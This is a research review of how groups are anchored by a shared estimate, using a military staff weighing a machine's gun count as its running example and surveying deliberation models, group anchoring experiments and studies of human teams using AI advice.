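Officers can also mistake agreement caused by the machine for independent support for its count. An officer whose private evidence pointed to 200 hears four colleagues give figures around 168. Their lower figures would be good evidence that the machine was roughly right if they had never seen its count. An officer who forgets that they had all seen it might raise the machine's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and lower the estimate to 152. If the others reason the same way, the whole group moves to 152 and appears to agree as strongly as before.

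Even if the estimate stays at 168, the staff may become too sure of it. The average of five independent figures with a standard deviation of 30 would fall within about 26 guns of the true number 95 percent of the time. A planner who did this calculation would report a range of 142 to 194, which leaves out the true number.

Some experimental evidence supports this mechanism. Participants in *Strategies for integrating disparate social information* gave more weight to peers who agreed with them and, to a lesser extent, to peers who agreed with one another. This is often reasonable, since independent people who agree are more likely to be right. But when everyone has seen the same machine estimate, an officer who relies on agreement to decide whom to trust will tend to discount the one colleague who ignored the estimate.

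### Speaking order

So far the officers have announced their figures at once. In a real meeting they take turns, and this alone can give the first speaker extra influence. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2018), in *Anchoring in Deliberations*, modelled a group whose members have no personal biases and consider one another equally reliable. Each time someone speaks, everybody else moves halfway towards the speaker's current figure. The members repeat the rounds until they agree.

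Suppose there are three officers and A speaks first. B and C each move halfway towards A's figure, so their new figures are half A's opinion and half their own. When B speaks next, C moves halfway towards B's new figure, which is already half A's opinion. C's figure is then half A's opinion, a quarter B's and a quarter C's own. B's quarter came entirely from C's own share, so A's share is still half.

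In the final consensus, each speaker has twice the influence of the next one to speak. Among five speakers, the shares are about 52, 26, 13, 6 and 3 percent. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad also ran simulations in which members differed in reliability and had to estimate how reliable the others were. The first speaker's advantage shrank when the others were much more reliable, but it didn't disappear.

Suppose a briefing opens with the machine's estimate of 120, and nobody mentions it again. Each officer gives it the same weight as their own estimate and moves halfway toward it, so the machine has a weight of 0.5 in every officer's figure. When the officers then average those figures with one another, the weight stays at 0.5, whether there are five officers or fifty. Officers with private estimates around 200 would settle around 160. If the machine's estimate were one of 51 equal opinions, alongside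 those of fifty officers, its weight should be about 0.02.

A senior officer's endorsement can have a similar effect. Suppose five officers have read the count, four of them hold a figure of 168, and the senior officer accepts 120. The plain average is 158, but the model gives a consensus of 143 if the senior officer speaks first and 166 if the senior officer speaks last. Both figures assume that the others consider the senior officer only as reliable as themselves. Under Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's rules, people who think a speaker is one grade more reliable than themselves move three-quarters of the way to the speaker's figure. If the other four saw the senior officer that way and the senior officer spoke first, they would immediately move from 168 to 132.

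Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, compared the effects of speaking order and social influence in simulated groups of 3 to 99 people. Members ranked three options, so the model is closer to a staff comparing courses of action than to one estimating numbers of guns. In groups of three, the most influential member's initial ranking was closest to the final one, or tied for closest, 64 percent of the time, against 54 percent for the first speaker's. The influential member's figure fell to 32 percent in groups of seven, while the first speaker's levelled off at around 35 to 37 percent in large groups. When the most influential member also spoke first, the final ranking in groups of 23 or more exactly matched that member's initial ranking.

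These results come from models, and Hartmann and Rafiee Rad report searching hard for established empirical evidence of this effect and finding none. The group members in the models are also only partly rational. A careful listener would notice that B's figure already included A's and would give it less weight, much as a careful planner would avoid counting the machine's estimate twice. Real officers may sometimes do this.

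Having everyone write down a figure and reveal it at the same moment is easy enough to try anyway. This removes the advantage of speaking first, but if the officers saw the 120 before they wrote, all five figures will still contain the common error.

### When anchoring improves a long negotiation

One recent result appears to point the other way. Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, studied groups that revise a shared proposal in many rounds. In each round, two people chosen at random from a population see the current proposal and negotiate a new one. Without anchoring, they settle on the median of three numbers: the outcome each of them wants and the current proposal. With anchoring of strength λ, they move only part of the way there:

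new proposal = (1 − λ) × median + λ × current proposal

Suppose the current proposal is to fund 120 guns and the two people want 180 and 220. The median of the three numbers is 180. They would agree on 180 if λ were 0, 150 if it were 0.5, and 132 if it were 0.8.

Anchoring makes the effect of the starting point fade more slowly. In the worst case, the expected effect of a different starting point halves each round without anchoring (λ = 0), but falls by only a tenth each round if λ is 0.8. An 80-gun difference would then take 4 rounds to shrink to 5 guns without anchoring, and 27 rounds with it.

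In the long run, however, anchoring can improve the result. An anchored proposal moves in small steps, so it averages over the wishes of many pairs, whereas an unanchored one keeps making large moves towards what each new pair wants. When people's wishes are spread evenly over the range, the unanchored process leaves them on average about 14 percent further from the outcome than the best possible proposal would. With λ at 0.8, this falls to less than 2 percent. Tu and Goel prove that stronger anchoring never makes the long-run average worse, though for some populations it doesn't help.

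This is consistent with the earlier models because the anchor here is the group's own latest proposal, which changes every round, whereas the machine's 120 is a fixed outside number that everyone has seen. Each new pair also arrives with wishes that the anchor hasn't altered, and these serve as new independent evidence. If the whole population had read the 120 beforehand and shifted their wishes towards it, the process would settle among the shifted wishes. "Better" here also means closer to what people want, which is a sensible goal for a budget. The number of enemy guns doesn't depend on what anyone wants, and few staffs estimating it will have time for 27 rounds.

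## Experiments comparing anchored groups with anchored individuals

In the models, discussion can weaken an anchor's effect, leave it unchanged or strengthen it, depending on who has influence and what evidence the members bring. Experimenters have looked for these effects in real groups, mostly by giving the same number to people who answer alone and people who answer together. The anchors came from questionnaires, business problems and court cases, not from AI systems, so the results may not fully apply to a machine's gun count.

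### Facts, probabilities and prices

Meub and Proeger (2016), in *Are groups 'less behavioral'?*, made the most direct comparison, with some participants working alone and others in groups of three. According to *Meub and Proeger (2014), Are Groups Less Behavioral?*, which summarizes an earlier draft, participants answered 15 questions, five each about facts, probabilities and prices. The anchors came from the answers of people who saw no anchor, a method that Palombi and colleagues later copied. Participants were paid 5 to 15 euros, depending partly on how accurate their answers were.

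In the draft, the anchoring index over all 15 questions was 0.34 for groups and 0.52 for individuals. If officers behaved the same way, changing the system's report from 120 guns to 280 would raise the median estimate by 83 guns for officers working alone and by 54 for groups.

The groups were less anchored than individuals on the factual questions, but just as anchored on probabilities and prices. Meub and Proeger (2017) reached the same conclusion in the journal version, *Are groups 'less behavioral'?*, and added that groups reduced anchoring on factual questions without eliminating it. The 0.34 and 0.52 come from the draft, so they are best treated as a rough guide to the size of the effect.

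The draft's figures also suggest that the split between types of question was less sharp than it sounds. If the overall index is a plain average and groups had no advantage on ten of the 15 questions, the gap on the other five would have to average 0.54 to produce the overall gap of 0.18. That is larger than the individuals' overall index. Groups probably did slightly better on some of the ten as well, by amounts too small or uneven to be statistically reliable.

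Meub and Proeger attribute the split to the kind of task. Psychologists call a task "intellective" if it has an answer that one person can show to be correct, and "judgmental" if it depends more on opinion or taste. On an intellective task, one member who knows the answer may be able to correct the whole group.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose one person in five knows the answer and ignores the anchor, while the rest have an index of 0.65. Individuals then average 0.8 × 0.65, or 0.52. A group of three has a 51 percent chance of containing nobody who knows the answer (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If all the groups with an informed member adopt the correct answer, groups average 0.51 × 0.65, or 0.33. These inputs were chosen to match the draft's results, and a real index uses medians, which can't be averaged this way. Still, a few informed members could produce a reduction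 of this size without anyone getting better at resisting anchors.

Although the number of enemy guns is a fact, a staff estimating it is in the favourable category only if somebody can demonstrate the answer. An officer with a new photograph of the missing guns can do that, and should be able to move the group a long way from 120. Officers who have only old reports and general experience are closer to people guessing a price.

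Participants also said whether they thought anchoring had been a problem. Groups and individuals gave similar answers, even though the groups had been less anchored. A staff therefore can't learn much by asking its members whether the machine's number influenced them.

### Discussion that moves a group away from the anchor

*The effects of group decisions and group-shifts on use of the anchoring*, published in *Social Behavior and Personality*, describes a study in which people saw either a high or a low anchor and made decisions first alone, then in a group, and then alone again. This let the researchers measure the group shift, the difference between what people choose together and what they chose beforehand.

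Groups were susceptible to anchors in much the same way as individuals, but people's choices after discussion were further from the anchor than their first, private choices. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that officers who never see the machine's count estimate 220 guns, and that those who see it estimate 160 alone and 175 after talking. Discussion has moved the estimate 15 guns away from the anchor, but the anchor still lowers it by 45.

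That counts as dampening, but discussion may not be the only cause. Like the pathologists in the AI experiment, the subjects were also taking a second look, which can change an answer by itself.

The move away from the anchor lasted after the groups broke up. This is encouraging for a staff, since officers go back to their desks after a meeting and put their own figures into annexes. If they had agreed on 175 in the meeting and returned to 160 at their desks, the meeting would have improved the briefing but not the annexes.

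Discussion may work this way because members bring their own numbers to it, an idea Palombi and colleagues credit partly to Whyte and Sebenius's *The Effect of Multiple Anchors on Anchoring in Individual and Group Judgment* (1997). Each member's preference acts as another anchor, and together these preferences can influence the group more than the outside anchor does. But the members' numbers can only pull the group away from the outside anchor if they differ from it, and people who read 120 before forming a view will bring numbers already too close to 120.

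### Groups that anchor as much but make smaller errors

Gavirneni and Xia (2009), in *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions*, used a standard problem from business research in which a newspaper seller must order copies before knowing how many people will want one. The seller loses money on unsold copies and misses sales if the copies run out.

The problem has a correct answer if the seller knows how demand varies. Suppose a copy costs $1 and sells for $4, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 200. One more copy is worth ordering as long as it has at least a one in four chance of selling, so the seller should order 150. Average demand is 100, and someone who starts from that number and adjusts too little might order 125.

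Gavirneni and Xia gave people several pieces of information that could serve as an anchor, and had them decide how much to order, either alone or in groups of three. People tended to choose whichever anchor was closer to the best order, rather than consistently anchoring on average demand. Groups were as inclined to anchor as individuals, but less prone to error.

Averaging could explain this combination, though group members may also have caught one another's arithmetic mistakes. In the invented example, suppose individual orders scatter around 125 with a standard deviation of 30. An individual's order is then typically off by about 39 copies. The average of three people's orders is typically off by about 30, even though the anchor still makes it 25 copies too low on average.

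Participants in the experiment could also choose among several anchors, and they chose fairly good ones, whereas the officer in the gun example has only the machine's 120. Showing the staff two or three independent counts might therefore help, provided they have some way to tell which is best.

### Damage awards in court

Juries often have to agree on a number after hearing other people's numbers. Hinsz and Indahl (1995), in *Assimilation to Anchors for Damage Awards in a Mock Civil Trial*, studied legal limits on damages, which reformers propose as a way to lower awards. Mock jurors moved their awards towards the limit, even though it only sets the maximum award and carries no information about how badly the plaintiff was hurt. If a jury would normally award $200,000, a limit of $1 million might therefore raise the award.

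A number in staff work could have a similar effect. If planners give 250 guns as the most the enemy could have, some readers may raise their best estimate, although the planners only meant to rule out higher numbers.

Lawyers also supply anchors by asking for a particular sum. Palo Alto University's summary of research on legal anchoring, *anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences possibly making court rulings biased*, concludes that a high demand gives the party making it a solid advantage. An absurdly high demand may work less well but still raises the award.

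Real juries seem to be more sceptical. In *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, Seidman Diamond, Murphy and colleagues examined deliberations in 31 cases in which juries awarded damages to 33 plaintiffs. Jurors often called the plaintiffs' requests irrelevant or even outrageous. Requests for pain and suffering had less influence than requests in categories with more objective evidence, presumably such as medical bills. Seidman Diamond and colleagues concluded that extreme requests may not have much undue influence.

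This evidence is valuable because the stakes were real and the jurors discussed the cases with one another. But the requests were not randomly assigned, so cases with larger requests may have involved more serious injuries, and no individuals decided the same cases alone for comparison. The jurors also knew that the plaintiff's lawyer wanted a high number. Officers may be less inclined to challenge a machine's count, because they have no similar reason to suspect their own software of exaggerating and because a count that comes with images looks more like a medical bill than a demand for pain and suffering.

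### Making groups explain their process, or compete

*The anchoring-bias in groups* (de Wilde, Ten Velden and De Dreu, 2018) reports three studies in which cooperative groups making numerical decisions were susceptible to anchors. Anchoring was weaker under process accountability, when members expected that they would have to explain how they reached a decision, and also when members were competitively motivated.

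Palombi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that groups are less anchored than individuals, but it was meant to find out whether anchoring occurs in groups, what makes it more or less likely, and how it works. The results on accountability and competition come from comparing groups with other groups. They can show that a meeting would be less anchored under one arrangement than another, but not that holding a meeting is better than leaving the question to one officer.

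The studies also tested two ways an anchor might affect a group's decision. It could quickly shift each member's private preference, or bias the exchange of information, so that people mention facts that fit the anchor and leave out facts that don't. De Wilde and colleagues found evidence of the early shift in preferences but no evidence of the biased exchange.

A biased exchange of information and individual anchoring would need different remedies. Suppose one officer knows about recent enemy losses and another knows about a reserve regiment. If the machine's estimate of 120 biased the exchange, the group would hear about the losses but never about the regiment, and the chair could fix this by asking everyone for contrary facts. If the 120 has already moved everyone's own estimate to around 160, both facts may come up, but the officers will adjust from 160. Withholding the machine's number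 until they have written down their own estimates should then help more than running the meeting well. Biased exchange may still happen on some staffs, particularly where each officer holds information that the others lack.

An earlier paper on process accountability, *Motivated information processing and group decision-making* (2007), suggests why such accountability might reduce anchoring even so. The paper predicts that groups more motivated to understand a problem will base their discussions more on information and less on members' existing preferences. If the anchor has mainly affected those preferences, a group that goes back to the evidence should be less influenced by the anchor.

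A commander can easily create this kind of accountability by telling the staff in advance that they will have to explain how they got from the machine's 120 to their own figure. Holding them responsible for being right is different, because an officer who fears blame for a wrong number may find it safest to repeat the software's number, so that some of the blame falls on the software.

Competition is harder to recommend because it gives rivals a reason to keep useful facts to themselves. Rivals may also examine one another's estimates more critically, which could explain the weaker anchoring. Asking one officer to argue for a different count might provide some of the same scrutiny without discouraging people from sharing facts.

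### Groups built around one trusted person

The main experimental claim that groups can amplify anchoring comes from Palombi and colleagues. They surveyed 264 students, each of whom named four to ten fellow students whose competence they trusted, and used the answers to form 31 groups of four. In ten groups everybody trusted everybody, in another ten the others trusted only one member, and in the remaining 11 nobody trusted anybody. The other 140 students worked alone.

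Each group sat around a table, as in a business meeting, and had nine minutes to answer six questions, half with a high anchor and half with a low one. Members did not answer individually first. Palombi and colleagues concluded that groups centred on one trusted person were more anchored than individuals, but the difference (p = 0.075) did not meet the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. They also reported that, on the low-anchor questions alone, groups without trust were more anchored than either individuals or mutually trusting groups (p = 0.028 for both comparisons).

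The published averages support nearly the opposite of this conclusion, because the researchers appear to have calculated their index incorrectly. If the conclusion were right, it would be worrying for a staff that defers to its colonel.

They scored answers as percentiles, which average 50 if the anchor has no effect, and used Meub and Proeger's rule to turn these scores into an index. The index is the percentile minus 50 after a high anchor and 50 minus the percentile after a low anchor, so it is positive if the answer has moved towards the anchor.

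On the price of "The Scream", mutually trusting groups averaged 22 after the low anchor and 82 after the high one. Under the rule, the index is the average of their distances from 50, which are 28 and 32, so it should be 30. The published index is 52, the plain average of 22 and 82. The published index equals the plain average on all six questions for these groups, and is always close to it for individuals.

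A plain average of the percentiles can't measure anchoring. It would be 50 both for people who ignored the anchors (50 after each) and for people whom the anchors moved as far as possible (0 after a low anchor and 100 after a high one). The published index therefore shows whether a group's answers were generally high or low. The table gives the averages over the six questions and the index calculated by the stated rule.

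| Who answered | Percentile after low anchor | Percentile after high anchor | Published index | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups without trust | 40.1 | 69.2 | 54.3 | 14.6 |
| Groups centred on one person | 39.5 | 75.8 | 59.1 | 18.2 |
| Individuals | 28.1 | 73.6 | 51.0 | 22.8 |
| Mutually trusting groups | 26.7 | 76.7 | 51.7 | 25.0 |

The results with low anchors show the mistake most clearly. Centralised groups averaged about the 39th percentile and individuals the 28th. The individuals were further below 50 and so closer to the low anchor, but Palombi and colleagues reported the centralised groups as more biased. At one point they write that bias was stronger for individuals than for groups without trust, which agrees with the corrected index but contradicts their conclusion.

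Their statistical test compares the averages for the six questions. The same test on the corrected index gives p = 0.028 in the opposite direction, with centralised groups less anchored than individuals on every question. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the six differences are smaller than half a point. The test also doesn't account for how much the groups differed from one another, and there were only ten groups of each type, so only about five saw each anchor on any question.

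The tables contain other apparent errors. The low-anchor figures on the first question, including the standard deviations, are identical for centralised groups and groups without trust, so somebody may have copied one set into the wrong place. The low-anchor average printed for centralised groups also matches the one for groups without trust, although the centralised groups' figures for the six questions average 39.5. Correcting the index doesn't fix these errors, so the corrected ranking is provisional.

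Averaging might also explain part of the ranking. A few enormous guesses made the unanchored answers extremely lopsided. For Facebook's net worth, the median guess was $50 million and the mean was almost $10 billion. Four people who average their guesses will therefore tend to give a higher answer than a typical individual, whichever anchor they saw. This would raise the groups' percentile after low anchors and look like resistance to them, while percentiles after high anchors have less room to rise. The researchers could test this by averaging the answers of four students who never met and comparing those averages with the real groups' answers.

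The researchers assigned people to conditions only partly at random. They formed the mutually trusting groups first, then the centralised ones, then those without trust, and the remaining students worked alone. Students whom many others trust may differ from the rest in knowledge or confidence. The researchers' observations of the groups also don't fit the corrected figures well. They saw groups without trust avoid discussion and settle on the anchor, yet those groups have the lowest corrected index.

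As in the models of unequal influence, trusted leaders amplify anchoring on average only if they are more anchored than their followers. Palombi and colleagues argue that leaders who can count on agreement may put less effort into the estimate and so become more anchored. That could be true of some colonels, but this experiment doesn't show it.

### Why the experiments disagree

With the corrected index, there is less to explain, but the studies still differ on whether discussion helps.

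| Study | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meub and Proeger | Facts, probabilities and prices | Groups of three and individuals | Groups less anchored on facts, equally anchored on the rest |
| *The effects of group decisions and group-shifts on use of the anchoring* | Decisions after a high or low anchor | The same people before, during and after discussion | Groups anchored much like individuals, but discussion moved choices away from the anchor |
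| Gavirneni and Xia | Ordering stock | Groups of three and individuals | Equal tendency to anchor, less error in groups |
| de Wilde and colleagues | Numerical decisions | Groups under different conditions | Less anchoring with process accountability or competition |
| Palombi and colleagues, as published | Six factual questions | Three types of four-person group, and individuals | Centralised groups more anchored than individuals |
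| Palombi and colleagues, corrected | The same | The same | Centralised groups and groups without trust less anchored, mutually trusting groups about the same |

The type of question probably explains some of the disagreement. Meub and Proeger found an advantage only where somebody might know the answer. Palombi and colleagues also asked about facts, but hardly any of their students could have known the answers, so discussion had little knowledge to bring out. For example, Apple's revenue in 2015 was about $234 billion, and the students' median guess without an anchor was $30 million.

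It should also matter when members form their own estimates. Three officers might each estimate 220 guns unaided and 160 after seeing the machine's count of 120. If they write down their estimates before seeing the count, the meeting starts with three figures of 220 and one of 120. Their equally weighted average is 195, a shift of 25 guns towards the machine, so the meeting would reduce anchoring compared with an officer working alone, who shifts by 60. If they see the count first, they arrive with three figures of 160. If somebody then adds the 120 as a fourth opinion, the average is 150, a shift of 70, so the meeting would increase anchoring.

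The experiments mostly don't separate these cases. In the study of group shifts, members judged alone before they met, but they had already seen the anchor. In Palombi and colleagues' experiment, the group received the anchor together, and nobody had written anything down. Most officers are probably closer to the members in the study of group shifts, because they will have seen the count on a display or in a report before the meeting.

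An anchor may also reach only some of the members. If one of the three officers has seen the machine's count of 120 guns and the other two haven't, their estimates are 160, 220 and 220. The average is 200, only 20 guns closer to the machine's count than if none of them had seen it. A staff could arrange this by keeping the count from a few people until they have made their own estimates. Experiments that show the anchor to everyone can't measure how well this works.

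In the temperature experiment by Salahshour and colleagues, a group's shared bias predicted later errors better than a participant's own bias did, which gives some reason to worry more about what members share. The "anchor" in that experiment was a participant's own first guess. People whose first guesses were too low tended to stay lower later, with a correlation of 0.43.

People with a larger individual bias were slightly less confident, though this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). A larger shared bias was not reliably linked to confidence. If staffs behave similarly, an officer who alone is far off may sense that something is wrong, but officers who are all off in the same direction would get no such warning.

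Studies can also disagree because they measure different things, such as accuracy and anchoring. Gavirneni and Xia's groups made smaller errors than individuals but were no less anchored. In Palombi and colleagues' experiment, an anchor could improve accuracy. The high anchor for Apple's revenue was $550 million, which was far too low but closer to the truth than most unaided guesses, so a student who moved towards it became both more anchored and more accurate.

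### The case for amplification

Experiments with ordinary anchors give only weak evidence that groups amplify anchoring. In Palombi and colleagues' data, once the index is corrected, only the mutually trusting groups look more anchored than individuals, by about two points. The standard error of those groups' index, estimated from how much their answers varied, is nearly three points. Their index was higher than the individuals' on four questions and lower on two, which could easily be chance.

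The evidence against amplification is only moderately better. Meub and Proeger's results range from less anchoring in groups to no difference, but a study of groups can miss a real difference because each group of three provides only one answer. Palombi and colleagues needed 124 students to get 31 groups. If the scatter among their groups is typical, an experimenter would need about 50 groups of each type, five times as many as they had, for a good chance of detecting a five-point difference in the corrected index.

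The experiments also leave out much of what could amplify an error on a staff. In the earlier model, the colonel's high rank and unusual faith in the software together amplified the machine's error. Palombi and colleagues' trusted students had no power over the others' careers, and nobody chose them for their faith in the anchor. A machine's count can also reappear at every briefing, whereas the participants in the experiments typically saw an anchor once and answered within minutes.

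To test whether discussion amplifies anchoring in staffs, an experimenter could randomly choose one officer to lead each group, give some of these leaders a reason to trust the machine's estimate, and show the estimate repeatedly over a day of planning. Officers working alone would need to see it just as often, since repetition might increase their anchoring too.

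## Human teams given AI advice, and teams of AI agents

Two experiments replaced the ordinary anchors with advice that came, or appeared to come, from an AI system. Groups followed the advice more than individuals did in one experiment, but relied on it less than individuals did in the other.

Most research on AI advice asks people to make choices, such as yes or no, which can hide a shift in their estimates. Suppose an officer would estimate 220 guns unaided, but gives the system's estimate of 120 a weight (w) of 0.4 and arrives at 180. If a researcher asks only whether the enemy has more than 150 guns, the officer says yes with or without the machine, and the researcher misses the shift of 40 guns. At a weight of 0.8, the estimate is 140 and the answer changes to no. How often people follow an AI's choice therefore does not measure w.

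### Groups that followed the AI more

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used to score this risk. Ninety-three people answered alone. The others formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chat room and had to agree on an answer.

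| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Followed the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Gave the correct answer | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The difference in accuracy between groups and individuals was not statistically significant. COMPAS was right on only 57 percent of the cases in the pool, so the groups lost most of what they gained from following its correct predictions by also following its wrong ones. They were no better than individuals at telling good advice from bad, but this would have mattered less with a more accurate AI. If the AI had been right 80 percent of the time and people had behaved the same way, groups would have scored about 67 percent and individuals 60.

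From the chat logs, the AI seems to have gained its influence in several ways. A bot opened each discussion by stating the AI's prediction, and many groups began by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Some members used it to break a deadlock, and one of them wrote "let's just go with the machine". Others cited it to support their own view.

Tie-breaking could account for most of the difference between groups and individuals. Forty-three of the groups had only two members because people had dropped out. If each member privately sided with the AI as often as people working alone did, groups of three followed their majority, and pairs who disagreed went with the AI, the groups would have followed the AI 77 percent of the time when it was right and 65 percent when it was wrong. The actual figures were 76 and 68 percent. The calculation is rough because it assumes that members judge independently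 and that all cases are equally hard. But it shows that a group can follow a machine much more often than its members would alone, even if none of them trusts the machine more.

A chief of staff might use the system's estimate to settle a disagreement in the same way. For example, one section might estimate 150 guns, another 210, and the system 120. If the first section started from the system's figure, that figure is not a neutral third opinion, though it may look like one.

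Chiang and colleagues also found that groups were more confident than individuals when they rejected a wrong prediction. Groups whose members judged defendants in different ways relied less on the AI but were no more accurate.

### Student teams that relied on it less

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 46 master's students. Twenty-two students worked alone and the rest worked in teams of four. The researchers simulated the AI by writing its answers in advance, 13 of them right and six wrong. They put nine of the right answers first so that the students would come to trust it.

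Each student first had a minute to answer privately. "AI-first" teams then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to discuss it. "Group-first" teams discussed the puzzle for a minute, agreed on an answer, saw the AI's answer and had another minute to reconsider. The table gives the share of wrong answers at each stage.

| | Private answers, combined | After discussion without the AI | Final answer |
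|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first teams | 42% | – | 21% |
| Group-first teams | 50% | 42% | 25% |
| Individuals with the AI | – | – | 31% |
| AI alone | – | – | 32% |

Teams were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one from the AI. Group-first teams relied on the AI less than AI-first teams did, but they more often kept a wrong answer when the AI's answer was right.

The experiment can't show which order is better. The final gap of four percentage points is less than one puzzle per team, and the AI-first teams started with better private answers. Natali and colleagues report six teams, but their error counts fit seven, three AI-first and four group-first. With three teams in each order, every team in one order would beat every team in the other by chance 10 percent of the time. With seven teams, this would happen about 6 percent of the time.

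Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers improved performance most, but their own counts for the group-first teams cast doubt on this. In those teams, discussion alone cut errors from 38 to 32, while seeing the AI's answer and talking for another minute cut them to 19.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why groups relied on the AI more in one and less in the other. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but online workers discussing a defendant in a chat room can't prove whether the defendant will reoffend. Also, only the students wrote down their own answers before seeing the AI's.

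### Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this second difference with 19 veterinary radiologists working individually. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw an AI's assessment along with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's assessment.

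When the AI flagged a finding, 71 percent of diagnoses made with the AI in view from the start agreed with it, compared with 65 percent of diagnoses from people who had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The software showed a flag when its confidence reached 60 percent, which allowed a sharper test, because findings just above and just below that threshold should have been much alike. The chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the threshold among people who saw the AI from the start, and by 11 points among those who had committed first.

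The radiologists who committed first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, or 5 percent of those where they had disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing first did not noticeably lengthen the work. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, but individual times varied so much that a small delay could have gone undetected.

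Whether committing first improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. For findings that radiologists usually agree about, people who committed first were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94 percent compared with 96. This AI was right on 94 percent of all findings, so people had little to gain by resisting it.

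An early commitment doesn't always fix someone's view. The pathologists who estimated percentages of tumour cells also made their own estimates first, yet they gave the AI a weight of 0.44 in their final figures. They had two weeks between the rounds, and they could move a numerical estimate partway towards the AI's, whereas a radiologist has to keep a diagnosis or reverse it.

Recording unaided estimates also lets a staff count the machine's estimate once instead of once per officer, a benefit that doesn't apply to a radiologist working alone. An officer who ignores a good machine makes less accurate estimates, but may still be useful to the group as an independent source.

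Whole teams can also commit to their first answer. In Gor, Sung and colleagues' *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), nine teams of experienced trivia players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems, and then made a final choice. They gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI suggestion 1.7 percent of the time, and missed a correct suggestion 3.9 percent of the time. But when one of the AIs agreed with the team's wrong first answer, the rate of missed correct suggestions rose to 64.5 percent. A staff's mistake could therefore become much harder to correct when a machine makes the same mistake.

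People may be just as impressed when machines agree with one another. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and decided again. Each AI was right 70 percent of the time. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five gave no further benefit. Strong agreement among the AIs led people to rely on them too much, while a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. If a staff runs several counting systems, showing only their average would hide any disagreement among them.

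### Keeping human and machine judgments apart

An organisation can choose never to show people the machine's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their shared answer becomes the decision, and if they disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer decides.

The procedure amounts to a majority vote of two people and a machine, with the second person voting only when needed. If h is the chance that a person is right and a is the chance that the AI is right, and their errors are independent, then

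accuracy = h × a + h × [h × (1 − a) + a × (1 − h)]

The first term is the chance that the first person and the AI are both right. The expression in square brackets is the chance that they disagree, in which case the second person is right with probability h. If people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the two disagree in 38 percent of cases, and the procedure is right in about 83 percent of all cases, more often than either alone.

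Berger and colleagues compared this with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and decides. They used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on skin cancer, colonoscopies, fake videos, news headlines, online reviews and rearrests. Independent judgment was more accurate in all ten. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was about 4.5 points overall.

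Its advantage came from making better use of correct AI answers. When people had the wrong answer and saw correct advice, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time. In such disagreements, a second person who knew nothing of the advice chose the AI's correct answer 71 percent of the time.

The procedure did worse than advice when the AI was wrong. People who saw wrong advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time, whereas the second person in the procedure sided with a correct first person only 47 percent of the time. People evidently often get the same cases wrong as a machine, even when they never see its answer. The procedure was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AIs in the datasets were right 77 percent of the time. If those gaps stayed the same, the procedure would lose its advantage with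 an AI that was right less than about 53 percent of the time.

It also takes more labour, since about 20 to 49 percent of cases needed a second person. Berger and colleagues recombined answers that people had already given separately rather than running the procedure live, so the second person didn't know there was a dispute. A real tie-breaker who knows that the software and a colleague disagree may guess which answer came from which.

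A staff could adapt this for numbers by getting a third estimate whenever the first two are far apart. Say the system counts 120 guns, one officer estimates 220 unaided and a second estimates 190. The median is 190. If both officers had seen the system's count and given it a weight of 0.4, their estimates would have been 180 and 162, and the median would have been 162. The datasets contain choices rather than numerical estimates, so they don't show how well this would work.

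### Arguing against the machine

Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the prevailing view. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave the role to GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model now several generations old. In 120 groups, members again judged whether defendants would reoffend. They made their own predictions, saw a risk model's recommendation, discussed it and voted. The advocate argued against the recommendation or the majority's opinion, and either asked questions only at the start or joined in throughout.

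Of the four versions of the advocate, only the one that argued with the recommendation throughout made groups significantly more accurate than groups without an advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. Because four versions were tested, this result (p = 0.047) could easily be luck. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong recommendations. The researchers had deliberately trained the risk model on data that left out many Black defendants with few prior crimes, and it performed worst on such cases. The gain in accuracy came mainly from the other cases, where the model performed better.

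People who argued with the most effective advocate also rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful. A staff that judged the technique by how a meeting felt might drop it even if it was working.

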